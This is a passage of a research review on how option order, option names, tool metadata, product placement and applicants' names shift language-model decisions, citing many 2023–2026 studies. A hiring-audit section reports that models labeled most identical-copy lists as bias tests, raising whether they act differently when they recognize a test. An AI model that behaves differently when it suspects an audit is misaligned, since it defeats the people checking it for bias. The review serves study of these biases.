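PriDe's formula also shows why reordering the options changes close choices more easily. With two options, let b be the log of the prior odds of A over B, and let c be the log of the odds of the first content over the second. The model answers A in the original order if b + c is above zero, and in the swapped order if b − c is above zero. Swapping the options changes which content it chooses when its preference for the letter is stronger than its preference for the content, that is, when |c| < |b|. In the example, |b| is 0.41 and |c| is 0.20, so the choice changes.

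Ok and colleagues tested both parts of this account on their 41 models and 12 benchmarks. They measured the gap between a model's two most likely letters in the original order. In a typical pairing of model and benchmark, a randomly chosen question that flips has a smaller gap than one that does not about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is still 76% among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so the gap is not just a proxy for accuracy.

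One of their examples is the question "Which type of energy does a radiator give off?", with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Phi-3-mini answered A in all four rotations, so it was right only when heat was at A. When heat was at B, C and D, it still got 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the option at A got the rest. The model's bias toward position A outweighed its tendency to choose the right answer.

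The other part of the account is positional skew, which measures how unevenly a model's answers are spread across the letters on the questions that flip. As with RStd, the overall unevenness in a model's use of letters, taken over all rotations, equals the flip rate multiplied by a second factor, here the skew. Suppose one model flips on 40% of two-option questions and answers A 55% of the time on those, while another flips on only 4% but always answers A on those. Both answer A 52% of the time overall, even though the first flips ten times as often.

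The skew follows the label prior closely. On four-option tests, flipped answers leaned toward the letters that PriDe's estimate of the prior favored, with a typical similarity of 0.87 on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Shuffling the letters in the estimate reduced the similarity to about zero. Dividing by the original estimate reduced the skew by about a third on average, while dividing by a shuffled one increased it by about a third.

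But PriDe's correction barely changed the flip rate. On tests with at least three options, 3.5% of questions stopped flipping and 2.7% started. This may be partly because PriDe uses the same average prior for every question, but Ok and colleagues do not separate this from other possible causes.

The study supports the idea that a model's uncertainty determines which answers flip and its prior determines which options they flip to. The evidence on uncertainty is only correlational. An intervention supports the claim about the prior, but it changed the models' output probabilities, not the processes that produced them. Newer models may have much weaker priors, since a conservative test found no positional skew in three recent OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions.

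### Does the letter or the position matter more?

Zheng and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the option letters, and removing them cut GPT-3.5's RStd on MMLU from 5.5 to 1.0. But LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B kept a sizable bias without letters, and the bias of Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B rose slightly on two of the three tests. They suggest that the letter and position effects may have partly canceled each other out in the two Llama-2 models.

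Results from question writing suggest that models respond to position. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* found that models writing multiple-choice questions put the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. The shift was significant in nine of ten models, and the odds of the correct answer being first rose by a factor of 1.76 overall. DeepSeek-Reasoner's share of correct answers in first place rose from 28.5% to 55.2%. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which put the correct answer third 48.5% of the time.

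These models clearly prefer certain positions regardless of the letters attached to them. But a model writing a question may simply put down the correct answer before inventing wrong ones, which would not make it choose the first option when answering someone else's question.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* tested the effect of the letters more directly by replacing them. A preference for particular letters should change when the letters do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. The rate for the last option varied more, at 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% respectively. The paper concludes that the bias depends primarily on position and secondarily on the label. However, A and 1 both come first in a familiar series, so the replacement might not remove a preference for early or late labels.

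Labels with no natural order avoid that problem. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) had a Qwen model choose the best of several images, each labeled with a two-character code unrelated to its position. The model picked the first image 51.8% of the time, when an even split would have given 27.8%. The preference must be for the position, though the result comes from a single model.

Neither an option's letter nor its position is the dominant cause in every model. The evidence for the letter comes largely from 2023 models that had to answer immediately with a letter, while newer experiments mostly point to position. Ok and colleagues' study cannot show which matters more, because each option's letter and position changed together.

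### Predicting a flip from a model's activations

A judge model compares texts, usually written by other models, and its verdict can change when the texts swap places. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) tried to predict whether a verdict would change from a single reading of the texts. They had four small judges compare pairs of responses, giving brief reasoning, then a confidence score, then a verdict. Just before the verdict, they recorded the judge's activations, the numbers that represent the current token inside the model.

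They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates the probability of a flip from a weighted sum of those numbers. The judge also compared each pair in the opposite order, but only to establish whether the verdict flipped. The researchers tested every probe on questions left out of its training data.

For comparison, they trained a baseline that used none of the judge's activations except its output scores. Its inputs were the judge's stated confidence, the difference between the judge's scores for the two verdicts, the lengths of the responses and which response the judge chose. The table shows how often each method gave a higher risk to a pair that flipped than to one that did not. Guessing would give 50%.

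| Judge | Verdicts that flipped | Baseline | Probe | Probe on a new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 57.8% | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 66.8% | 76.2% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 77.6% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 50.8% | 62.1% | 73.4% |

The first three columns come from 534 pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark for judge models. The last comes from 1,802 pairs in MT-Bench, another benchmark, on which the researchers did no further training. The probe beat the baseline for all four judges. Its lead grew to between 11 and 13 points when the researchers compared only pairs on which the judge had chosen the same response, so the probe was not just detecting which response the judge was about to choose.

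Random variation does not explain the flips. On 100 pairs, repeating the comparison in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the responses changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that helps predict a flip, but not that the judge uses that information or that it causes the flip. The activations might reflect how hard a pair is to judge, for example, and hard pairs may flip more often. Consistent with this, the judges' original verdicts matched the benchmark's answers on 60% to 69% of the pairs that did not flip, but only 47% to 51% of those that did. If the probe is detecting difficulty, it could work well even if erasing the information it uses would leave every verdict unchanged.

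To test for a cause, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the behavior changes. *One Bias After Another* found a direction in the activations of reward models that separates lists with the correct answer first from lists with it last. Removing the information along that direction reduced position bias in many cases, but did not eliminate it or help every model equally.

*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* reports a similar experiment with Llama-3.2-3B. Before the model had written any options, probes on its activations for the question text could partly predict where it would put the correct answer. The researchers took 200 questions for which the model had put the answer at A, and added a vector pointing from typical "A" activations toward typical "B" activations. In the best setting, this moved the answer to B in 22.2% of cases, compared with about 8%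 to 10% for random vectors of the same length.

That is evidence of a causal effect, but the vector changed more than position. It sometimes left the options where they were and made the model mark the wrong one as correct. In another case, the model had written a question about the world's largest desert, with the Sahara at A. After the change, it wrote one about the largest continent, with Asia at B.

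## Does the name of an option or tool outweigh its description?

An option's name can outweigh its description, especially when the two suggest different things. When researchers swapped which option was called "yes" and which "no", one typed decision model changed most of its decisions, even though the written definitions were still provided. Agents choosing among tools that do the same job usually respond less to a tool's name than to its description, input fields or position in the list. But the tools in those experiments all had names that suited the job, so the two sets of results conflict less than they appear to.

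### How typed decision models work

To sort a support ticket, for example, a program sends a typed decision model the ticket, a question and a list of options, each with a short name and a written definition. The model gives every option a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(option i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

TypeSafe released Jev, the first model sold for this purpose, on September 15, 2026. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 papers published within nine days of the release. They found that Jev's clearest advantages were its speed and its price of $0.042 per million input tokens. Developers use such models to route requests, control agents and judge other models' outputs.

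TypeSafe advertises a type-error rate of 0%, meaning that Jev never returns an option outside the list. Sun and colleagues point out that this follows from how Jev computes its output. The 0% rate is not evidence that Jev chooses among the listed options based on their definitions.

### Swapping "yes" and "no"

Sun and colleagues tested this with 1,200 questions, 300 from each of four tasks. The tasks were checking invoices, reviewing records of agents' work, classifying security alerts and deciding whether a customer needs a human. Each question had two definitions to choose between, such as "A human should inspect this run" and "No human attention is warranted". Normally "yes" named the first and "no" the second. In the other version, Sun and colleagues swapped only the names. The input stated the new pairing, so a model that followed the definitions would choose the same definition as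 before and return the other name.

The table shows how often three models chose a different definition after the swap.

| Option names | Laya | Open-Jev | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 76.9% | 19.5% | 32.5% |
| false/true | 49.7% | 47.8% | 31.9% |
| absent/present | 47.8% | 24.1% | 15.2% |
| negative/positive | 48.3% | 23.4% | 4.2% |
| rejected/accepted | 45.8% | 8.2% | 13.8% |
| 0/1 | 6.5% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
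| A/B | 6.0% | 26.0% | 1.7% |

The 0/1 row controls for the change of order. On Laya, the flip rate was 70.4 percentage points higher for yes/no than for 0/1. Laya's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of case, fell from 87.2% to 28.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

For security alerts, AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a real attack a higher score for "this is an attack" than it gives a false alarm. A perfect ranking gives 100% and a random one 50%. Laya's AUC across the four tasks fell from 93.8% to 23.2% after the swap. It could still tell the two kinds of case apart, but it ranked about 77% of pairs in the wrong order.

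Suppose the model gives the name "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the real attack and 0.2 for the false alarm, and keeps doing so after the swap. "Yes" now means "not an attack", so the real attack gets only a 0.1 probability of being an attack, while the false alarm gets 0.8. Any threshold low enough to flag the real attack also flags the false alarm, so changing the threshold cannot fix the ranking. Laya's AUC would have fallen to 6.2% if it had followed only the names, and stayed at 93.8% if it had followed only the definitions.

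A fixed preference for the word "yes", like the preferences for certain letters discussed earlier, would not explain the reversed ranking. With only such a preference, the swap would have moved all of Laya's scores in the same direction and left their order unchanged. The negative/positive pair looks more like a fixed preference, because it flipped 48.3% of Laya's decisions but only lowered AUC from 82.6% to 75.8%.

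Laya had used yes/no and false/true as answers during training, but not the other three pairs with opposite meanings. Those three still flipped 47.3% of its decisions on average, compared with 63.3% for the two familiar pairs. Familiarity therefore explains the smaller part of the effect.

Jev's yes/no flip rate was 32.5%, about 24 times the 1.33% noise floor given earlier. Its AUC fell from 81.5% to 58.1%, so the swap removed most of its ability to rank cases correctly but did not reverse the ranking. Open-Jev flipped less often on yes/no, but this may be partly because it favored one definition regardless of the case. Its balanced accuracy was only about 60% even before the swap.

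Random strings behave much like 0/1 and A/B. Their average flip rates were 6.9% on Laya, 11.7% on Open-Jev and 2.0% on Jev. Before the swap, the models were also about as accurate with random strings as with those neutral names. A developer with a two-option question therefore loses little by choosing meaningless names.

Longer lists gave different results. On 683 questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the options' original names with letters changed 52.4% of Laya's decisions and cut its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. In one question, the options were possible results of a short computer program, and each option was named after its number. Laya correctly chose "The exact integer result is 0". When Sun and colleagues moved every name to the next description, the name "0" was paired with "The exact integer result is -17", and Laya chose that option.

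### Where the name enters the model

Few developers would define "yes" as no, so the swap tests an extreme case. Azizi and colleagues studied a more ordinary one, in which the name is sensible but cannot convey the whole rule. They generated support tickets and wrote policies, such as escalating a ticket when a customer on the Enterprise plan asks for a refund, which were stated only in the option definitions. One version of Laya decided 74.2% of 3,500 tickets correctly when the options were named "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were named A and B. Neither pair of names contradicted the definitions, so the sensible names had led the model away from the rule.

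On ordinary classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, deleting all the definitions left the same model's accuracy at about 85%. The model could use the definitions, since it got 79.7% right when the names were only A and B, but it made little use of them when the names were meaningful.

The model VON returned exactly the same probabilities whatever the names were, because it writes only each option's definition into its input and uses the name afterwards to report the answer. Laya writes the name followed by the definition. Azizi and colleagues changed the single expression that controls this in each model's code, without retraining either model. The table gives the resulting accuracy on 833 classification questions.

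| Model | Names fit the definitions | Names are A, B, … | Names contradict the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, as released | 84.9% | 79.7% | 13.6% |
| Laya, names removed from input | 80.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| VON, as released | 85.1% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
| VON, names added to input | 85.7% | 85.1% | 22.8% |

The two interventions are unusually direct evidence of a cause. In an early version of their paper, Sun and colleagues attributed the effect to the "constrained decision head", the part of the model that turns its internal state into probabilities for the listed options. But the head stayed the same in both interventions, yet the effect disappeared from one model and appeared in the other. Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model without such a head, also improved by 12.0 points on the support tickets when A and B replaced the meaningful names.

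How a model computes its scores may still affect how much a name counts. Laya scores one marker token per option, while Open-Jev averages over every token of the name and the definition. Sun and colleagues suggest that this averaging lets the longer definition dilute the name's effect. The two models also differ in other ways, so this explanation is a guess. Nobody outside TypeSafe can check what Jev does internally.

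Leaving the name out can make a model less accurate. Laya lost about four points on the classification questions, where the names were informative, and VON falls to chance if the developer supplies no definitions. Removing the name also doesn't ensure that a model processes the rest of the request correctly. Adding "Is it false that" to a yes/no question should reverse the answer, but on about 97% of questions VON answered as though the words were not there.

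Developers can't rely on the model's confidence to catch these errors. When names and definitions conflicted, Laya's more confident decisions were more likely to be wrong. A system that accepts confident decisions and sends doubtful ones to a person would therefore accept the decisions that most need review. Telling Laya that the names were arbitrary raised its accuracy on the tickets by only 1.4 points, while renaming the options raised it by 15.1 points.

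If the names have to keep their meaning, a developer can ask each question twice, once with the real names and once with A and B, and set aside the cases where the answers differ. On the tickets, this set aside 19% of cases, and Laya got 89.2% of the rest right. Azizi and colleagues cite Tang and Zheng's count that, of the 27 early papers to which the check applied, only one had tested whether renaming the options changed decisions.

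### Adding an option that nobody would choose

Even with neutral names, an option's probability depends on the rest of the list. Song and colleagues showed that Jev's answers depend on the order of the options. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested whether the answers also depend on which other options are present. They fixed their hypotheses, questions and analysis code before collecting data from about 300,000 requests to Jev.

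If each score z depends only on its own option, the odds of A against B are exp(z_A − z_B), and adding an option C cannot change them. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Rajput and colleagues took A to be the correct category for a text and B its strongest wrong rival, and measured

ΔL = ln(P(A)/P(B)) with C present − ln(P(A)/P(B)) without C.

They averaged over orders and repeated every request to remove the effect of random variation. On the 647 texts for which both answers were plausible, adding one option typically moved the log odds by 0.17 to 0.56, depending on the option and the dataset. A shift of 0.3 would lower a probability of 70% to roughly 63% or raise it to roughly 76%. Even adding an option from an unrelated subject had an effect, though that option received at most 0.1% of the probability.

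A paraphrase of the wrong answer had the largest effect. The correct answer's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, and most of the paraphrase's 12.4% came from the original wrong answer. Under strict independence, the correct answer would have fallen to about 49%. Jev's behavior is arguably more sensible, because wording the same wrong answer twice should not make the right one less likely.

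The shifts caused by unrelated options are harder to justify, and they grew with the length of the list. With 255 options, most of them from other subjects, the typical shift was about 1.0 in log-odds, enough to turn a probability of 70% into 46% or 86%. Renaming the options "Option 37" and so on, with the original names moved into the descriptions, did not reduce the effect, so it comes from the presence of the other options rather than from the names.

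Adding one option seldom changes the decision itself. Across all the banking questions, most kinds of added option changed Jev's top choice 5% to 6% of the time, compared with about 1% when Rajput and colleagues repeated a request. Comparing probabilities across different lists is riskier, for instance by reusing a threshold after adding a category. Asking a separate yes/no question about each option almost entirely removed the effect of the other options, but picking the option with the highest "yes" probability then gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often.

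### Choosing among equivalent tools

An agent often has several tools that can do the same job, such as five weather forecast services. Any of them is a correct choice, so researchers measure how unevenly the model chooses rather than its accuracy.

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) sorted 50 real services from the marketplace RapidAPI into ten groups of five, so that all the services in a group did the same job. They used GPT-4 to form the groups and write 100 requests for each group, then checked the results by hand. Seven models handled every request with the group's five services listed in each of the five cyclic rotations. The models reasoned briefly and then called at most one service.

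The measure of unevenness is total variation distance. If P_i is the share of choices that went to service i, out of K services, then

δ = ½ · Σ_i |P_i − 1/K|.

Suppose five services get 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5% of the choices. These shares differ from an even 20% by 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 points. Half the sum of these differences is 40 points, so δ is 0.40, meaning 40% of the choices would have to move to make the shares even. With five services, δ is at most 0.80, when one service gets every choice.

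Blankenstein and colleagues computed δ once for services and once for positions, then averaged the two.

| Model | Services | Positions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
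| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

The separate scores are more useful than the average because models that choose differently can have the same average. A model that always picks the same service scores 0.80 for services and 0 for positions, while one that always picks the top of the list scores 0 for services and 0.80 for positions, so both average 0.40. A high service score also doesn't mean that shuffling the list would change a model's choices, since the first model would pick the same service in any order. In most groups, the models favored either particular services or particular positions. Position mattered more where no service stood out, just as it matters more in multiple-choice tests when two answers are close.

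To find out why the models preferred certain services, Blankenstein and colleagues changed the names and descriptions shown to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They again used total variation, this time to compare each model's choices before and after a change. For Gemini, scrambling the descriptions of the services and their input fields shifted the choices by 0.450. Scrambling only the most popular service's description shifted them by 0.419, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services shifted them by 0.338. Replacing names with random 20-character strings had smaller and less consistent effects. The results for GPT-3.5 were similar.

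Descriptions thus had more influence than names in this experiment, but the comparison is not quite even because scrambling a description destroys far more information than scrambling a name. Exchanging two services' descriptions reversed their popularity in one group but changed almost nothing in another. Across the 50 services, a linear model with seven features, including the similarity between description and request, explained less than 40% of the variation in popularity.

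Familiarity from training may explain some of the rest. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of references to one language-detection service. Afterwards, the model chose that service 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6% but still less than an even share.

The proposed remedy uses a small model, Qwen3-14B, to list the suitable services, and software then picks one of them at random. On a test with eight candidates per request, 99.6% of the services the model listed were suitable, and it found 88.6% of the suitable ones. With this filter, GPT-4.1 mini's service score fell from 0.338 to 0.108 and its position score from 0.422 to 0.079, so their average fell from 0.380 to 0.094.

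A random pick is fair to the companies that sell the services, but it is the right choice for the user only if the services are interchangeable. If one is faster or more reliable, an even split sends some requests to worse services.

### The effect of each field, net of position

In a newer study, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) separated the fields more carefully and found that one BiasBusters had rated as unimportant does matter. They studied tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside software. Such tools often share a name but accept different inputs. Among 169 tools named "send_email", they found 78 different sets of input fields.

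They gave five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini, requests for five common tasks such as sending an email. The tools on offer differed in only one respect: the server name, the tool name, the description or the input fields. To separate that difference from position, Li and colleagues fitted the model

P(choose tool i) = exp(βx_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j + γ_j),

where x_i is 1 if tool i has the version under test and 0 otherwise, and γ_i is the advantage of being in position i. Between two tools with no position effect, a β of 1.48 means that the model picks the tested version 81% of the time, and a β of 3.82 means 98%.

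Those two values are the median sizes of the clear effects of server names and input fields in comparisons of three tools. Input fields had the largest clear effect in 19 of 30 combinations of task and model. Models tended to prefer separate fields, such as "owner" and "repo", to a single combined one. Descriptions that explained the inputs had a clear positive effect in 21 of the 30 combinations. Tool names had a clear effect in only six of the 29 combinations that Li and colleagues could estimate.

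When tools differed only in server name or tool name, models often chose by position. In one task with two such tools, all five models picked the first one in 92% to 100% of trials. But when the user asked to copy someone in on an email and only one tool had a "cc" field, every model chose that tool every time, even when it came second.

The name of an input field can strongly affect which tool a model chooses. Li and colleagues renamed the field "to" as "recipient_id" in one of two otherwise identical email tools, and the models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When the new name was "receiver", they chose it 35% to 51% of the time. The likely reason is that "recipient_id" suggests an account number, which the user's request didn't contain, rather than an email address. When both tools had the same written explanation of the field, the drop mostly disappeared.

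Without an explanation, the misleading name could lead models to choose the wrong tool. When the only tool with a "cc" field also used "recipient_id", three of the five models chose it in 53% to 67% of the trials that required a copy. In the other trials, they chose the tool that could not send a copy.

### Shopping agents

Shopping agents show similar effects. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and tags, and let Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose what to buy.

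All three models preferred the top row, but GPT-4.1 favored the first column, Claude the two middle ones and Gemini the right-hand side. For Claude, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made it about five times as likely to sell. For Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top helped it about as much as halving its price.

Tags also changed what agents bought. A "Sponsored" tag lowered a product's chance of being bought from 10% to between 8% and 9%. An "Overall Pick" tag raised it from 10% to 24.3% with Claude, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini. Allouah and colleagues assigned the tags at random, so the tags carried no information about quality. In a real shop they might carry some, so an agent that trusts them is not necessarily making a mistake.

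The same is true of descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents without inventing features. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but the most successful one raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

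Position still mattered when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page, so the effect doesn't come from how they read the page's layout. Telling them to ignore position did not help much. The preferences can also change without warning. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row, but the official release favored the top.

### Misleading names and merely different names

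Names seem to have a strong effect in typed decision models and a weak one in tool choice mainly because the experiments changed them in different ways. Sun and colleagues gave options names that contradicted their definitions. Li and colleagues compared tool names like "send_email" and "send_gmail", which both suit the task. The random strings in BiasBusters removed information without suggesting anything false. Swapping names among services that do the same job also cannot mislead a model about what they do. Names had little effect in typed models too when Sun and colleagues used random strings.

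In the tool experiments, the name closest to contradictory was "recipient_id". The tool given that name got at most 10% of the choices, when an even split would have given it half. A short name can therefore mislead large language models too. Azizi and colleagues also found that when Qwen2.5-7B wrote out its decisions on the support tickets as text, it got 93.0% right with fitting names and 79.3% with contradictory ones.

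Explanations seem to help in one case but not the other. A written description largely canceled the effect of "recipient_id", while Laya followed "yes" and "no" even though its input included the definitions. Laya has about 421 million parameters, and the tool study used much larger models. The word "yes" is also a possible answer to the question, whereas the name of an input field is only a clue about what a tool accepts. A typed decision has one right answer, but several equivalent tools all fit the request, so small differences in wording can have more influence on which tool is chosen.

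None of these tool studies directly compared the effect of a tool's name with that of its description, which would mean swapping the names of two tools that do different jobs, such as reading a file and deleting it, and leaving their descriptions in place.

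## Do the names of people and companies change decisions about them?

A person's name on a job application can change what a language model decides, but in recent models the average effect is small. In the largest audit covered here, the only 2023 model favored applicants with White-sounding names by about two percentage points. Later models showed no clear preference or favored Black-sounding names by up to three points. A second audit, of five newer models, found no difference that remained significant after statistical correction. A small average effect can still include many changed decisions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Company names had a far larger effect on one model in a simulated insider-trading test.

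### Correspondence audits

In a correspondence audit, researchers send out applications that are identical except for a name that signals race or gender, then compare the replies. Each pair of applications is a minimal pair. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago this way in a study published in 2004. White-coded names, meaning names distinctive of White Americans, got about 50% more callbacks than Black-coded ones, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms and found a gap of 1.6 points within the same employer and occupation. These figures come from the summary in Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

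A person's name has no bearing on whether they are qualified, but it can suggest their social class or that they were born abroad, as well as their race. If an audit finds that changing the name changes the decision, that alone doesn't show that race is the reason.

New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In June 2026, a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday must face most of a lawsuit alleging that its screening tools discriminate, which Workday denies, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the judge in November to stop applicants from suing as a group, and that a hearing is due on March 9, 2027.

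### Fourteen models and one changed name

Gao, Jiang and Yan used language models as hiring managers in place of human employers. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings in the US, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a White-coded name and the other a Black-coded name. Each model assessed one applicant at a time and answered only "yes" or "no" to offering a phone screen.

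GPT-3.5-turbo favored White-coded names by 2.12 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black-coded names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

Gender showed a similar pattern in 13 of the models. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, while ten of the other twelve favored women. The largest gap was 5.80 points, for Claude 3 Haiku.

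Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal comes from the later training developers use to shape a model's behavior. Their results fit this explanation but don't test it, because the study didn't compare any model before and after such training. The claim about older models is based only on GPT-3.5-turbo.

GPT-3.5-turbo's gap looks similar to the human ones, but the comparison depends heavily on the measure used. The model approved 91% of applicants, so those with White-coded names got only about 2% more callbacks, compared with 50% more in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study. But the model rejected applicants with Black-coded names about a quarter more often than those with White-coded names.

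### Pairs that get different answers

If both applicants in a pair get a yes, or both get a no, the pair adds the same amount to each group's callback rate and cancels out of the gap. Only discordant pairs, in which the two applicants get different answers, carry information about it. GPT-3.5-turbo produced 1,396 of these. It said yes only to the White-coded name in 953 and only to the Black-coded name in 443, so the gap is

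(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12%.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. If the model had no overall preference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, and about 698 would favor each group. Writing b and c for the two counts, the test statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 185.6.

If there were no real preference, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A smaller audit could easily have missed the gap. With a fiftieth of the data (about 480 pairs), the same proportions would give counts of about 19 and 9. The statistic would then be (10 − 1)² / 28 = 2.9, which is not significant.

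The table applies the same calculation to six of the models.

| Model | Yes to White-coded name only | Yes to Black-coded name only | Discordant pairs | Gap in points | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 953 | 443 | 5.8% | 2.12, favors White-coded | 185.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% | 3.01, favors Black-coded | 143.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 511 | 895 | 5.9% | 1.60, favors Black-coded | 104.3 |
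| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 0.67, favors Black-coded | 46.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 871 | 904 | 7.4% | 0.14, not significant | 0.6 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | 0.16, not significant | 0.5 |

The share of discordant pairs is a flip rate, and it can be high even when the gap is close to zero, just as multiple-choice answers can flip often without favoring any letter. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers in twice as many pairs as GPT-3.5-turbo, but its changes went almost equally in both directions. Gemma-4-31B rarely changed its answer but has a clear preference. An employer who checks only the gap would conclude that GPT-oss-120b is safer, even though that model may be more likely to change an applicant's result because of their name.

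The names may not have caused all of these changes. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and treated the answers as deterministic, but they didn't send identical applications twice to measure how much the answers varied without a name change. GPT-oss-120b's results are especially hard to interpret because it answered yes for 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt and the set of postings were the same. A difference that large suggests something besides the names affected its answers.

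### Five newer models and three kinds of decision

The format of an audit's questions might also affect its result. In a test on charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage by sending 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B.

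For each of the three areas, Vohra and Ravikiran took 12 profiles and put each one under 40 different names. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked it among four. In each area and format, the researchers planned to compare Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and female names with male ones, which made 36 comparisons in total. About two of 36 tests would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction, and the reversal did not appear.

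The evidence for a difference in the hiring ratings was borderline. Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, White names had an advantage of only 0.2 percentage points.

#### What the audit could have detected

Finding no difference means little if an audit could not have detected one, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but their margins of error included zero. The analysis can reliably detect large disparities, but not ones as small as those in dispute.

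Equivalence tests give stronger evidence that an effect is small. An ordinary test checks whether the data rule out an effect of zero, and failing to rule it out does not show that the effect is small. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects at least as large as a margin set in advance. The margins here were the differences Lukk had reported, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. The effect counts as smaller than the margin if its whole 90% interval lies between minus and plus the margin.

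For the hiring ratings, the interval extended to 0.084 points, just inside the margin, so an advantage for Black names as large as Lukk's is unlikely. An advantage half that size fits the data well. For the hiring rankings, the original sample could rule out only effects above 0.174 positions. After seeing that result, Vohra and Ravikiran collected 12,000 more ranked applications, which lowered the bound to 0.052. The rankings in lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of the published size.

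#### Why ties reveal nothing

The models always gave equal rank to four copies of one application under names associated with four different races. They also tied every set of copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. The instructions allowed ties, and a tie is appropriate when qualifications are identical. These ties don't show whether a name would affect a close choice between applicants with different qualifications.

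The ties also cannot show that models hide a racial preference when they recognize a test. When asked in an open question what the request was for, the models described 89% of the lists with different races as fairness or bias tests, and the same share of the lists with different hobbies. The audit has no cases with identical text that the models failed to recognize as tests, so it cannot show whether the ties came from the identical text or from the models recognizing a test.

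Vohra and Ravikiran therefore drew all their ranking results from lists of four applicants with different qualifications. Across the lists, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and at each position in the list. The models called only 2% of these lists fairness tests.

In these lists, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference between the two is within the margin of error, so position may not matter more than names. Even so, in an audit that doesn't balance the order, a position effect of that size could be mistaken for a preference for whichever group is listed first more often.

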